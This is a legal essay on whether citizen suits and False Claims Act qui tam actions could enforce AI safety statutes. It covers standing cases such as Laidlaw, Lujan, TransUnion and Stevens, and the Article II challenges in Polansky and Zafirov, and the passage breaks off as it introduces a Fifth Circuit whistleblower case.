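# Qui tam and citizen suits as models for private enforcement of AI rules

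## Who may sue to enforce a public rule: standing and the Laidlaw case

In the United States, public officials bring most of the cases that enforce public rules, but Congress also lets private people bring some. Many environmental laws passed since 1970 allow a person affected by a violation to sue the violator. The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Either kind of suit could in principle be used to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). How far it could be used depends largely on constitutional law, above all on who may sue in federal court.

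Suppose a federal statute requires AI developers to run a safety test on their models and publish the results, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer skips the test, but nobody has been harmed yet. Who could sue the developer?

The government is the obvious candidate to sue. In public enforcement, an agency or the Attorney General sues and collects the penalty for the treasury. Congress could also write a private right of action into the statute, which lets private persons sue over a violation, usually for harm to themselves. It could provide for a citizen suit, in which a private plaintiff sues in its own name to make the developer run the test, and any penalty normally goes to the treasury. Or it could provide for a qui tam action, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf in return for a share of the recovery.

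The government can sue over the skipped test without identifying a victim, but a private plaintiff in federal court usually has to be a victim.

### The three elements of standing

Article III of the US Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", which the Supreme Court takes to mean that a plaintiff must have standing. The usual test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must show an "injury in fact" that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a favourable decision must be likely to redress it. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, so this test applies only in federal court. Pierce (2001), in *Issues Raised by Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, traces the injury requirement to 1970 and the causation and redress requirements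 to 1973, and finds little support for any of them in the Constitution's text or in older cases.

*Lujan* concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior to make sure that projects they fund do not threaten listed species. The Secretary limited that duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members had visited habitats near American-backed projects, one in Egypt and the other in Sri Lanka, and both said they meant to return but had no date in mind. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, held that such "some day" intentions did not establish an imminent injury. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, though he conceded that requiring the two women to buy plane tickets first might seem trivial.

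Another of the group's arguments matters more for AI rules. The Act allows "any person" to sue over a violation, and the court of appeals had reasoned that this gave everyone a right to see the consultation procedure followed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress cannot turn every citizen's shared interest in officials obeying the law into an individual right just by passing a statute. So a clause in the AI statute allowing "any person" to sue over a skipped test would not by itself give anyone standing to sue in federal court. Scalia distinguished the unusual case in which Congress offers a cash bounty to a private plaintiff who sues for the government's benefit, as in a qui tam action.

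### How a citizen suit works

Citizens sue private companies under the Clean Water Act of 1972 more often than under any other environmental statute. The Act's *Citizen suits* section in the U.S. Code sets out the procedure and defines "citizen" as anyone with an interest that is or may be "adversely affected".

A would-be plaintiff first writes to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state and the alleged violator, then waits 60 days. According to Agu, Covington and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Citizen Suit Provisions in Federal Environmental Law*, the wait gives the violator a chance to comply voluntarily and the government a chance to step in. If the EPA or the state has gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violator, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit but may join the government's if it is in federal court. Otherwise the citizen's suit goes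 ahead. The EPA may intervene, and the court cannot enter an agreed judgment until the Attorney General and the EPA have had the text for 45 days.

A court that finds a violation can issue an injunction ordering the defendant to comply and can impose civil penalties. The penalties go to the treasury, not to the plaintiff. The plaintiff can recover its costs, including reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, if it wins or substantially wins and the court thinks an award appropriate.

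Citizens generally cannot sue over violations that have already ended. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act to exclude "wholly past" violations, although, as Pierce explains, a plaintiff who believes in good faith that the violations are continuing may still file. *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) gave a similar limit a constitutional basis. A company had failed for seven years to file required reports on hazardous chemicals, and it caught up during the 60-day notice period. The Court held that a judgment could no longer do anything for the plaintiffs, since the penalties would go to the treasury and there was no continuing violation to stop. Congress could get around *Gwaltney* by drafting a statute differently. It has no such way around *Steel Co.*

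### Laidlaw: mercury in the North Tyger River

Laidlaw Environmental Services ran a hazardous waste incinerator at Roebuck, South Carolina, and held a permit to discharge treated water into the North Tyger River. The permit capped the mercury in that water and required the company to monitor and report its discharges. Laidlaw repeatedly broke the mercury limit. The plaintiffs' lawyers, at the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (SCELP), learned this without an informant. SCELP's *Water and Wetlands* recounts that a review of the state's own records turned up years of violations.

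Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sent its notice letter on April 10, 1992. The company then tried to use the bar on duplicate suits to block the group from suing. It invited the state to sue it, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, according to *Clean Water Act* in the planning-law newsletter CP&DR. The settlement required the company to pay $100,000 and make "every effort" to comply. A state court approved it on June 10, and Friends of the Earth filed its own suit two days later. After a seven-day hearing, the federal district court decided that the state had not been prosecuting diligently and let the citizen suit proceed.

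In 1997 the district court found 489 violations of the mercury limit, 420 of the monitoring requirements and 503 of the reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2000) points out that the last two counts overlap and include many technical errors on forms. Thirteen of the mercury violations came after the suit began. The court refused an injunction because the company had substantially complied by the time of the ruling, but it imposed a penalty of $405,800. It also found no demonstrated harm to the environment, which was a problem for the plaintiffs.

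Friends of the Earth appealed for a larger penalty, but the court of appeals held that the case was moot (no longer a live dispute) and threw out the existing penalty too. It reasoned that only a penalty was still at stake, and that a penalty would not redress any injury to the plaintiffs. In January 2000 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

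The plaintiffs' evidence of injury came from people who lived near the river. Noble (2002) describes their statements in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw and the Increasingly Broad Standard*. One man lived half a mile from the plant and thought the river looked and smelled polluted. He wanted to fish, camp, swim and picnic there, but did not, because he was concerned about the company's discharges. Others had given up walking, birdwatching or wading. One woman believed the discharges had lowered the value of her home.

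In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington), Ginsburg wrote that standing depends on injury to the plaintiff rather than to the environment, so the plaintiffs could have standing even if the river was unharmed. *Standing and Mootness After Laidlaw* (Johnston 2000) highlights her practical point that a plaintiff can prove a permit violation without proving any damage to the river, so requiring that proof at the outset would make it harder to establish standing than to win the case.

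The remaining objection was that a worry is not an injury. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Court had refused to let a man challenge police chokeholds because he could not show a realistic threat that officers would choke him again. Ginsburg distinguished that case because nobody disputed that Laidlaw was discharging more than its permit allowed when the suit began. The only open question was whether the neighbours' decision to stay out of the water was reasonable, and the majority thought it plainly was.

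The company argued that a fine paid to the government does not redress a private plaintiff's injury. Ginsburg replied that penalties deter, and that a sanction that stops a continuing violation and prevents its return is a form of redress for someone who faces harm from it, whoever receives the money. She gave weight to Congress's finding that Clean Water Act penalties deter future violations, but accepted that in another case the deterrent effect might be too remote to support standing. *Steel Co.* did not bar the suit, since the violations in that case had ended before the plaintiffs sued.

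The company had meanwhile closed the incinerator. The Court sent the question of whether the closure made the case moot back to the lower courts, where the company would have to make it "absolutely clear" that the violations would not recur. This burden is heavier than the one a plaintiff carries at the start of a suit, so a violator who reforms after being sued is in a worse position than one who reforms before.

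Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the majority had made the injury requirement "a sham". He wrote that a person might suffer from pollution that leaves the environment unharmed, but would have to explain how, and that "concern" did not explain it. He objected just as strongly to the reasoning on penalties. If deterrence were enough for standing, he argued, an accident victim who feared a repeat could demand that the defendant pay damages to other victims. He also argued that a group that can threaten penalties far larger than its members' injuries becomes a "self-appointed mini-EPA" and can use that threat to extract settlements that fund its favourite projects.

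Scalia's complaint about the evidence has some merit. Noble, who welcomed the ruling on penalties, faulted the Court for ignoring causation, and the majority never asked whether the company's mercury had anything to do with the smell of the river. Still, the decision is narrower than Scalia feared. It depends on an ongoing violation in a known place, near people who had reason to go there. Kennedy asked in a separate opinion whether private suits for public fines intrude on the President's powers, but the Court did not decide that question.

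### Fear and future risk after Laidlaw

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) showed how much *Laidlaw* had depended on the violation being certain. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They dealt with people the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that did not meet that test. The majority distinguished *Laidlaw* because the illegal pollution there was admittedly under way, while these plaintiffs could only guess whether anyone was listening to them. But a footnote acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm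 instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) was stricter still about suits for damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put alerts on the files of 8,185 people, wrongly marking them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports with the alert to third parties for 1,853 of them, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. The Court held that those people had standing but that the other 6,332 did not, because nobody outside the company had seen the same false label in their files.

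Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared two people suing a polluting factory in Maine, according to commentary on the legal news site JD Supra. Only the landowner next door may sue, not the plaintiff in Hawaii, even if Congress gave both a right to statutory damages. Kavanaugh also held that a risk of future harm that has not occurred cannot by itself support a claim for damages, but it can support a claim for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough.

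The law firm Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) highlights the decision's limits on "informational injuries", meaning injuries from not receiving information that the law entitles a person to have. Most of the class had received mailings in a form that broke the law, and could not sue over that either. According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, only Ramirez had shown that he even opened his. Four justices dissented. Thomas, this time siding with the plaintiffs, argued that the violation of a person's private legal right had historically been enough to let that person sue.

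### The skipped test in court

Like the plaintiff in Hawaii, a citizen who merely objects to the skipped test cannot sue in federal court.

The best case for standing starts from *Laidlaw*. The violation continues until the test is run, and a court order to run it would end the violation. The plaintiff should depend on the model and have changed its behaviour because of the missing test. A hospital, for example, might have stopped using the model to sort patients or paid for its own test. It could argue that its concern is reasonable because Congress required the test on the view that untested models may be dangerous. The hospital would not have to prove that this model is dangerous, just as the neighbours in *Laidlaw* did not have to prove damage to the river.

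The neighbours in *Laidlaw* feared a substance that really was being discharged illegally into their river, whereas a skipped test releases nothing. The hospital would be harmed only if the model has a defect, the test could have revealed it, the developer would have been willing to fix it after seeing the result, and the defect now shows up in this hospital. A court following *Clapper* would probably call that chain speculative and treat the hospital's spending as its own choice. The monitoring and reporting violations in *Laidlaw* seem closer to the skipped test, but those were litigated alongside hundreds of illegal discharges, which caused the neighbours' injuries.

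The argument for standing is stronger when the violation harms the plaintiff more directly. If a hospital paid for a tested model and received an untested one, it has lost money, which is among the most concrete kinds of injury. But the hospital would then be suing over its own contract, and would have standing only because it made one. When the danger is to the public at large, as with a model that might help someone build a weapon, no one has a particular connection to the harm like that of the people in Laidlaw who lived near the river.

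The duty to publish test results offers another route to standing. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court allowed voters to sue for information about an organisation's political finances that they said election law required it to disclose. An insurer or a prospective customer might similarly sue for test results that had to be published under the AI statute. *TransUnion* makes this harder because a plaintiff must now show some further harm from going without the information, but the majority distinguished laws that entitle the whole public to it. The claim is therefore still arguable, and it is strongest for a plaintiff with a definite use for the results, such as an insurer pricing a policy. One complication is that there are no results to disclose until somebody runs the test.

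Even a plaintiff with standing might not obtain a penalty. The developer could run the test and publish the results within 60 days of receiving the notice letter, and *Steel Co.*, which also concerned late paperwork, would then rule one out. The public would at least get its test, but a developer who expects this can put off every test until somebody complains, and it will face the $1 million penalty only if the government sues.

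### How often citizens sue private violators

*Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) has the fullest data, taken from Justice Department records of federal environmental cases from 2001 to 2016, with gaps filled from a commercial database of court filings. About 18 percent of the cases were enforcement suits against private parties. Most of the rest challenged the federal government over its regulations, permits and procedures. These cases include suits by companies and trade associations against rules they disliked, so 18 percent understates the share of enforcement suits among cases that environmental groups bring.

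Citizen suits add a little to public enforcement but come nowhere near replacing it. About 19,000 facilities hold Clean Water Act discharge permits, and state and federal authorities brought roughly 10,500 enforcement actions over the 16 years. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun put citizen suits under the same programme at 170, or 1.6 percent of the government's figure. That looks too low, because they also report 170 as the number in a sample of 400 suits out of about 1,250. Scaling up the sample gives around 530 suits, or 5 percent.

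Citizen suits are also spread unevenly across states. California averaged 20 suits a year against private parties and Washington eight, while only three other states averaged more than three. A single organisation filed 40 percent of the California cases in the sample. Money may be part of the reason. Environmental groups won legal fees in only 17 percent of the cases they litigated, although that figure comes mostly from suits against the government.

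More than 85 percent of the enforcement suits by environmental groups were under the Clean Water Act. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun attribute this partly to the reports that permit holders must file, which make violations relatively easy to spot. The publication duty in the AI statute would similarly expose a test that a developer skipped, since anyone could notice that the results were missing. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect that a developer had run a test badly or reported it selectively.

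## Suing for a share of the government's claim: the Stevens case

An employee who worked on a safety test would know if the developer had rigged it. A citizen suit offers that employee legal fees at best, while the False Claims Act (FCA) offers a share of the money the government recovers. Congress passed the FCA in 1863, after contractors had sold the Union Army spoiled food, rifles that did not fire, and the same horses several times over. *The Private Rights Model of Qui Tam* (Leitner, 2024) recounts that the Act's Senate sponsor, Jacob Howard, described offering a share as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue".

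### How a False Claims Act suit works

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives the current range as $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. Those amounts still apply in 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled that year's increase after a lapse in government funding left it without price data for October 2025, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

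The private person who sues, called the relator, files the complaint with the court in secret and gives the government a copy and substantially all the evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days, and the court can extend this for good cause. Unlike a violator under the Clean Water Act, an FCA defendant gets no notice letter and does not receive the complaint until the court orders it served.

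Before the seal expires, the government must decide whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator remains a party, although the court can limit how many witnesses the relator calls. If the government declines, the relator runs the case, but the government can ask for copies of the filings and can join later if it shows good cause.

The government can also end a case against the relator's wishes. It can dismiss the suit once the relator has had notice and an opportunity for a hearing, or settle it if the court finds the terms fair. The relator can drop the suit only with the written consent of both the court and the Attorney General.

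A successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it declines. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. A relator who planned the fraud may get less, and one convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing. If the relator sues alone and the case is clearly frivolous, the court can make the relator pay the defendant's legal fees.

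Suppose a vendor sells a federal health agency an AI model for reviewing medical bills. The vendor says the model catches 95 percent of improper bills, although it caught only 70 percent in the vendor's own tests. The agency pays 50 invoices and loses $10 million as a result. Triple damages come to $30 million. If the court sets the penalty at $20,000 per invoice, that adds $1 million, for a total of $31 million. An engineer who reported the false figure would receive between $4.65 million and $7.75 million if the government took over the case, and between $7.75 million and $9.3 million if it declined. The treasury would keep at least $21.7 million, more than twice what it lost.

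Rewards on this scale attract people who have nothing new to report. In the 1930s and 1940s, relators copied their complaints from criminal indictments and claimed a share of money the government was already pursuing. Congress responded in 1943 by barring suits based on public information, and the number of suits fell sharply. In 1986 it again allowed such suits by relators who were themselves the source of the information. Today a court must normally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations already disclosed in the news media or in certain federal proceedings and reports, unless the relator is an "original source" or the government objects to the dismissal.

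### What the Act recovers

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. That is more than twice the estimated number of Clean Water Act citizen suits over 16 years.

The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* put that year's settlements and judgments at $6.89 billion, also a record. Cases that relators had started accounted for $5.34 billion of it. Relators received $330 million, about 6 percent of the money from their cases and far below the statutory minimum of 15 percent. National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) calls the figure "curious" and suggests that some awards may not yet be final, or that much of the money came from claims the relators had not raised.

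Another likely reason is that the government pays relators only from money it has collected, while the headline total includes judgments that defendants are still appealing. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) cites a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, as an example. The relators' share looks more normal over the long run, at 16 percent of recoveries since October 1986 ($9.96 billion of $60.97 billion).

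Cases that the government declined produced only 13 percent of that $60.97 billion. The government may be picking the strongest cases, or defendants may settle more readily when they face the Justice Department. Either way, relators have mostly brought the government information that it then used itself. In the year to September 2025, however, declined cases produced an unusually high 43 percent of the qui tam total.

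### Why a relator has standing

A relator usually has lost nothing to the fraud, so it is not obvious why one can sue in federal court when the conservationists in *Lujan* could not. The Supreme Court explained why in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a few months after *Laidlaw*. Scalia, who had dissented in *Laidlaw*, wrote the opinion.

Jonathan Stevens used to work for the Vermont agency. He alleged that it had overstated the hours its staff spent on projects funded by the Environmental Protection Agency and so obtained more grant money than it was owed, according to Cane's case brief on the decision. Vermont argued that the FCA did not apply to states. The Court added the question of standing shortly before oral argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the case.

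If the allegations were true, the United States had plainly suffered two injuries, since it had lost money and someone had broken its law. Stevens had suffered neither. Scalia refused to solve this problem by treating Stevens as the government's agent and his bounty as a fee, because the Act gives the relator an interest in the lawsuit itself, and not just a right to be paid out of the government's winnings.

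The bounty did not give the relator standing either, although Scalia's remark about cash bounties in *Lujan* might have suggested that it would. Someone who bets on a lawsuit also stands to gain from the result, but the bet does not mean the defendant's conduct injured them. A plaintiff must seek to prevent, or be compensated for, the violation of a legal right, and a relator has no right to a bounty until the case is won.

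Stevens had standing through assignment, the transfer of a legal claim from its owner to someone else. For example, a business that is owed money can assign the debt to a collector, who may then sue for it even though the debtor never harmed the collector. Scalia held that the FCA could reasonably be read as "effecting a partial assignment of the Government's damages claim", so Stevens could rely on the government's injury.

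Scalia found further support in history. In thirteenth-century England, private people began bringing qui tam actions to get into the royal courts, which mostly heard matters that concerned the Crown. Parliament later passed statutes that let informers sue even if they had suffered no injury, and the first US Congress passed several of its own. Because Article III limits federal courts to the kinds of dispute that courts traditionally resolved, Scalia considered this history "well nigh conclusive". Together with the assignment theory, it left "no room for doubt" that a relator under the FCA has standing. He added in a footnote that the Court was not deciding whether such suits violate Article II, which gives executive power to the President.

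Stevens still lost. The Act imposes liability on any "person", and courts presume that this word does not include a state unless Congress indicates otherwise. Scalia found no such indication, since the section of the Act that lets the Attorney General demand documents expressly defines "person" to include states, while the section on liability does not. Triple damages are also a form of punishment, which courts presume Congress does not mean to impose on governments. Two justices dissented, and Ginsburg wrote separately that the federal government might still be able to sue a state under the Act. But a relator cannot, so if a state agency lied about an AI system to win a federal grant, an employee who knew of the lie could not sue the agency under the FCA.

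### Assigning an injury to the law itself

A developer that skips a required safety test takes no money from the treasury. If Congress added a qui tam provision to the AI statute, the violation of the law would be the only injury the government could assign to a relator. Lawyers call this a sovereign injury, as opposed to a "proprietary" injury to the government's money or property. The government can sue over a sovereign injury alone, and does so whenever it prosecutes a crime that cost it nothing, but *Stevens* did not settle whether a relator can do the same.

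Siegel (2023), in *The New Standing Problem and Its Legislative Solution*, argues that Congress should use qui tam to get around *TransUnion*, the credit bureau case. A company that wilfully broke the credit reporting law would forfeit a sum to the United States instead of owing damages to the consumer, and whoever sued to collect it would keep a share. Under such a law, the 6,332 people whom the Court turned away could have sued as relators.

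Siegel's best evidence is that the First Congress allowed informers to sue people who harboured runaway sailors, ships' captains who sailed without written contracts with their crews, and federal marshals who neglected the census. None of these offences necessarily cost the government money. Siegel reasons that if Article III covers the kinds of case the framers knew, it must cover these. He concedes that Scalia relied on history and assignment together, so history alone might not be enough.

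Thomas Lee, later a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, made the main argument against this view in 1990. If Congress can assign any claim the government has, it can create a government claim in every statute and hand it to the public by adding a bounty. The injury requirement would then mean very little. Under *Lujan*, an "any person" clause cannot create standing, and it would be odd if adding a small reward could.

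Siegel replies that standing often depends on technicalities of this kind, and that a driver facing a "No Left Turn" sign may still make three right turns. This describes the law fairly, but it may not persuade justices who think the injury requirement protects the President's control of law enforcement, as the majority described it in *TransUnion*.

The law professor Myriam Gilles uses the ordinary rules of assignment to distinguish claims the government can assign from those it cannot. Someone who is owed money can assign the debt, but a victim of false imprisonment cannot assign that claim because it is too personal. Gilles argues that the government's interest in having its laws obeyed is likewise unassignable. Leitner reaches a similar result from the older distinction between private rights, such as those arising from property and contract, and public rights, which belong to the community.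 On Leitner's account, the FCA is valid because fraud costs the government money, but a qui tam provision for purely regulatory offences would not be.

Leitner also asks whether triple damages let FCA relators collect on the sovereign injury as well, and thinks the 30 percent cap prevents this. It does in the AI vendor example, where the largest possible award, $9.3 million, is less than the $10 million the agency lost. But the award could exceed the loss despite the cap if the penalties were more than a third of the loss, as they might be for a vendor that sent thousands of small invoices.

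Siegel's argument from the early statutes is stronger, although some historians point out that they led to few lawsuits. The wording of *Stevens* favours Leitner and Gilles, because Scalia mentioned both injuries and then described only a "damages claim" as assigned. *TransUnion* seems to favour them too, because it allows only plaintiffs who have been "concretely harmed" to sue a private defendant over a violation of federal law. Read literally, though, that would also rule out qui tam suits under the FCA, and Leitner doubts that the Court meant to overturn *Stevens* without mentioning it.

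### Bow ties and expired patents

The courts faced this question in a dispute about bow ties. The Patent Act prohibits marking an unpatented product as patented to deceive the public. Until 2011 it allowed anyone to sue for the fine, up to $500 per offence, and keep half. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, bought several bow ties from Brooks Brothers and found them marked with two expired patents, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq.

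A district court dismissed Stauffer's suit in 2009. It considered any harm to competition speculative, and doubted that the government could assign a bare interest in seeing its laws enforced. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, reversed in 2010. Amster Rothstein & Ebenstein's *‘ANY’ Person Has Standing for False Marking Claim in Use* quotes the court's central point, that a violation of the statute "inherently constitutes an injury to the United States". The government could have sued over that injury, so Stauffer could too. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) notes that the court did not say whether the injury was sovereign or proprietary, because it thought either would do.

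*Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* is therefore the most useful precedent for a qui tam provision in an AI safety statute. Its reasoning would let a relator sue over a skipped test without showing that the test would have revealed anything. But the decision does not bind the Supreme Court or the other federal appeals courts, and it came 11 years before *TransUnion*. Weeks before *Stauffer*, a district court in Pennsylvania held in a case against the toy maker Wham-O that the government cannot assign a purely sovereign injury. The Federal Circuit later vacated that ruling as moot.

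By then, suing under the false-marking law had become a way to make money. In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* (2009), the Federal Circuit had held that the fine applied to every falsely marked article. A company that sold 100,000 hats with an expired patent number on the label could now be fined up to $50 million, and half of that could go to the first person to sue. A lawyer for the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Congress that plaintiffs had filed more than 600 such suits in 2010.

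The government had little control over false-marking suits because the statute did not provide for a sealed complaint or allow the government to take over a case. Senator Charles Grassley, who had led the effort to strengthen the FCA in 1986, objected to the false-marking provision for this reason. In 2011 Congress repealed the provision and instead allowed businesses to seek compensation if false marking had harmed them as competitors.

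An AI statute could cause the same trouble, because missing test results would be even easier to spot than an expired patent. Total liability under the $1 million penalty would also vary widely depending on whether Congress counted violations by model, by day or by customer.

### AI companies that sell to the government

The FCA already covers one version of the skipped test. If a developer sells its model to a federal agency and falsely certifies that it ran the test, each invoice may be a false claim. The agency has paid for something it did not get, so the relator can rely on the agency's proprietary injury, and the dispute over sovereign injuries does not arise.

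Federal spending on AI gives this practical importance. Fina and Suzor report in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They expect most cases to concern exaggerated claims of accuracy, concealed bias or weak data security. In one of their examples, a health contractor hides the fact that its model recommends wrong diagnostic codes, which leads the government to overpay.

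Fina and Suzor discuss such suits as a prospect and do not name any that a relator has filed or a company has settled. The closest cases may be those against contractors that knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements, which the Department of Justice lists among its current work. These cases also concern a promise about how a system was built and protected, which the paying agency cannot easily check.

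A relator would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Fina and Suzor think this will be difficult because even developers often cannot explain what their models do, and a model may have changed by the time the case reaches court. The difficulty is greatest when the dispute is about an error nobody anticipated. It is much smaller when a company measures 70 percent and reports 95, and it is minimal when a company certifies a test it never ran.

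The false statement must also have been material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. If the agency knew it was buying an experimental system, the vendor can argue that the agency may have accepted some mistakes and would still have paid if it had expected a few more. A contract that makes payment conditional on the safety test would weaken that argument. The vendor might still say that the untested model worked well. If it did, the agency's loss could be small, and the penalties on each invoice would make up most of the claim.

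If a developer that sells only to the public skipped the same test on the same model, the FCA would not apply, because the developer would have made no claim for government money.

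## The challenge from presidential power: Zafirov and NAACP v. xAI

Congress could close that gap by adding a qui tam or citizen-suit provision to the AI statute. The developer could then object that enforcing federal law is the President's job, and that Congress cannot give it to an engineer or a campaign group. This objection is separate from standing and is called the Article II challenge, after the part of the Constitution that sets out the President's powers.

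Suppose the armed forces rely on the model whose developer skipped the safety test, and the President wants the company left alone. The Attorney General can decline to sue, but if a private plaintiff can sue anyway, the President's decision does not protect the company. In 2026 the Justice Department raised almost the same objection to a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The three arguments from Article II

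The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. A relator is not appointed at all and takes on the role by filing a complaint. Challengers argue that this violates the clause because a relator does an officer's work, suing in the government's name for money owed to it.

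The Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to the President. Challengers take this to mean all executive power, including the power to sue for public penalties, so Congress cannot give any of it to private people. The Take Care Clause tells the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Challengers infer that the President must be able to control enforcement, which includes deciding that a particular violation is not worth a lawsuit. These two arguments overlap, and lawyers usually make them together.

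Defenders of qui tam answer with history and with the government's control over the suit. The First Congress passed the qui tam statutes that Scalia cited in *Stevens*, and it evidently did not think they took away any of President Washington's powers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied on the same history when its full court upheld the FCA against an Article II challenge in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (2001). The court also stressed that the government can take over a relator's case or end it, which leaves the executive in charge.

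Citizen suits date only from 1970, so the historical argument is weaker for them. Their defenders argue instead that a citizen-suit plaintiff sues in its own name over its own injury, much as an employee does under civil rights law or a business does under antitrust law. Few people think those suits take power from the President.

### Polansky and the power to dismiss

The Supreme Court settled much of the question of who controls a qui tam suit in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor, alleged that a company he had worked for helped hospitals overcharge Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The government declined to take over the case, and Polansky pursued it alone for years. The government then decided the case was costing it more than it was worth and asked the court to dismiss it.

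The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the government can drop a relator's case even after declining it at the start, as long as it first joins the case. The judge then applies Rule 41, the ordinary rule for plaintiffs who want to drop a lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the government will satisfy the rule "in all but the most exceptional cases". It does not have to prove that the relator's claims are weak.

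Thomas dissented, arguing that the government gives up its power to dismiss a case if it declines to take it over at the start. He also wrote that there were "substantial arguments" that qui tam violates Article II, and that a long history cannot by itself excuse a violation of the Constitution. Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with the majority about the FCA. He also agreed with Thomas that the constitutional arguments were substantial, and said the Court should consider them in an appropriate case. The Court takes a case if four justices vote to hear it, and three had now shown an interest in the constitutional question.

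### Zafirov: is a relator an officer?

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a physician, sued several medical providers in Florida, alleging that they misrepresented patients' conditions to Medicare (Goodwin, *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open*, 2026). Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case under the Appointments Clause in September 2024, reasoning that relators are officers who appoint themselves. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*, no federal court had dismissed an FCA case on this ground before. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Mizelle has since ruled the same way in a second case.

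Zafirov and the United States both appealed, and on September 1, 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, unanimously vacated the ruling. Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer must hold a "continuing position" established by law and must exercise significant authority. Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that the panel decided the case entirely on the first requirement, relying on two earlier Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when asked was not an officer. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), it held the same of a merchant who valued imported goods in a particular customs dispute. A relator's role is similarly occasional, because it lasts for only one lawsuit and no successor takes it over.

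This reasoning would equally protect a qui tam provision in an AI statute, since a relator suing over a skipped test would hold no continuing position. But the panel did not decide the harder question of how much authority a relator exercises. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* observes that the judges talked mostly about control at oral argument, yet control plays almost no part in their decision. The panel sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the district court, which had not ruled on them.

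Every federal appeals court to decide whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions violate the Appointments Clause has now upheld them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that this agreement, together with the proceedings remaining in the district court, makes the Supreme Court less likely to take the case at this stage.

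Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reported that challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits when the decision came out. In the Fifth Circuit case, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the court to strike down the qui tam provisions "at the panel stage or en banc", meaning by the full bench. The en banc request matters because the full bench decided *Riley*, and a three-judge panel has to follow that decision.

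### A whistleblower from a vaccine trial

With those challenges still pending, the Fifth Circuit strengthened the government's control over relators in *Jackson v. Ventavia*, decided on November 13, 2026. Of these cases, it is the most similar to one in which an engineer reports a rigged safety test.

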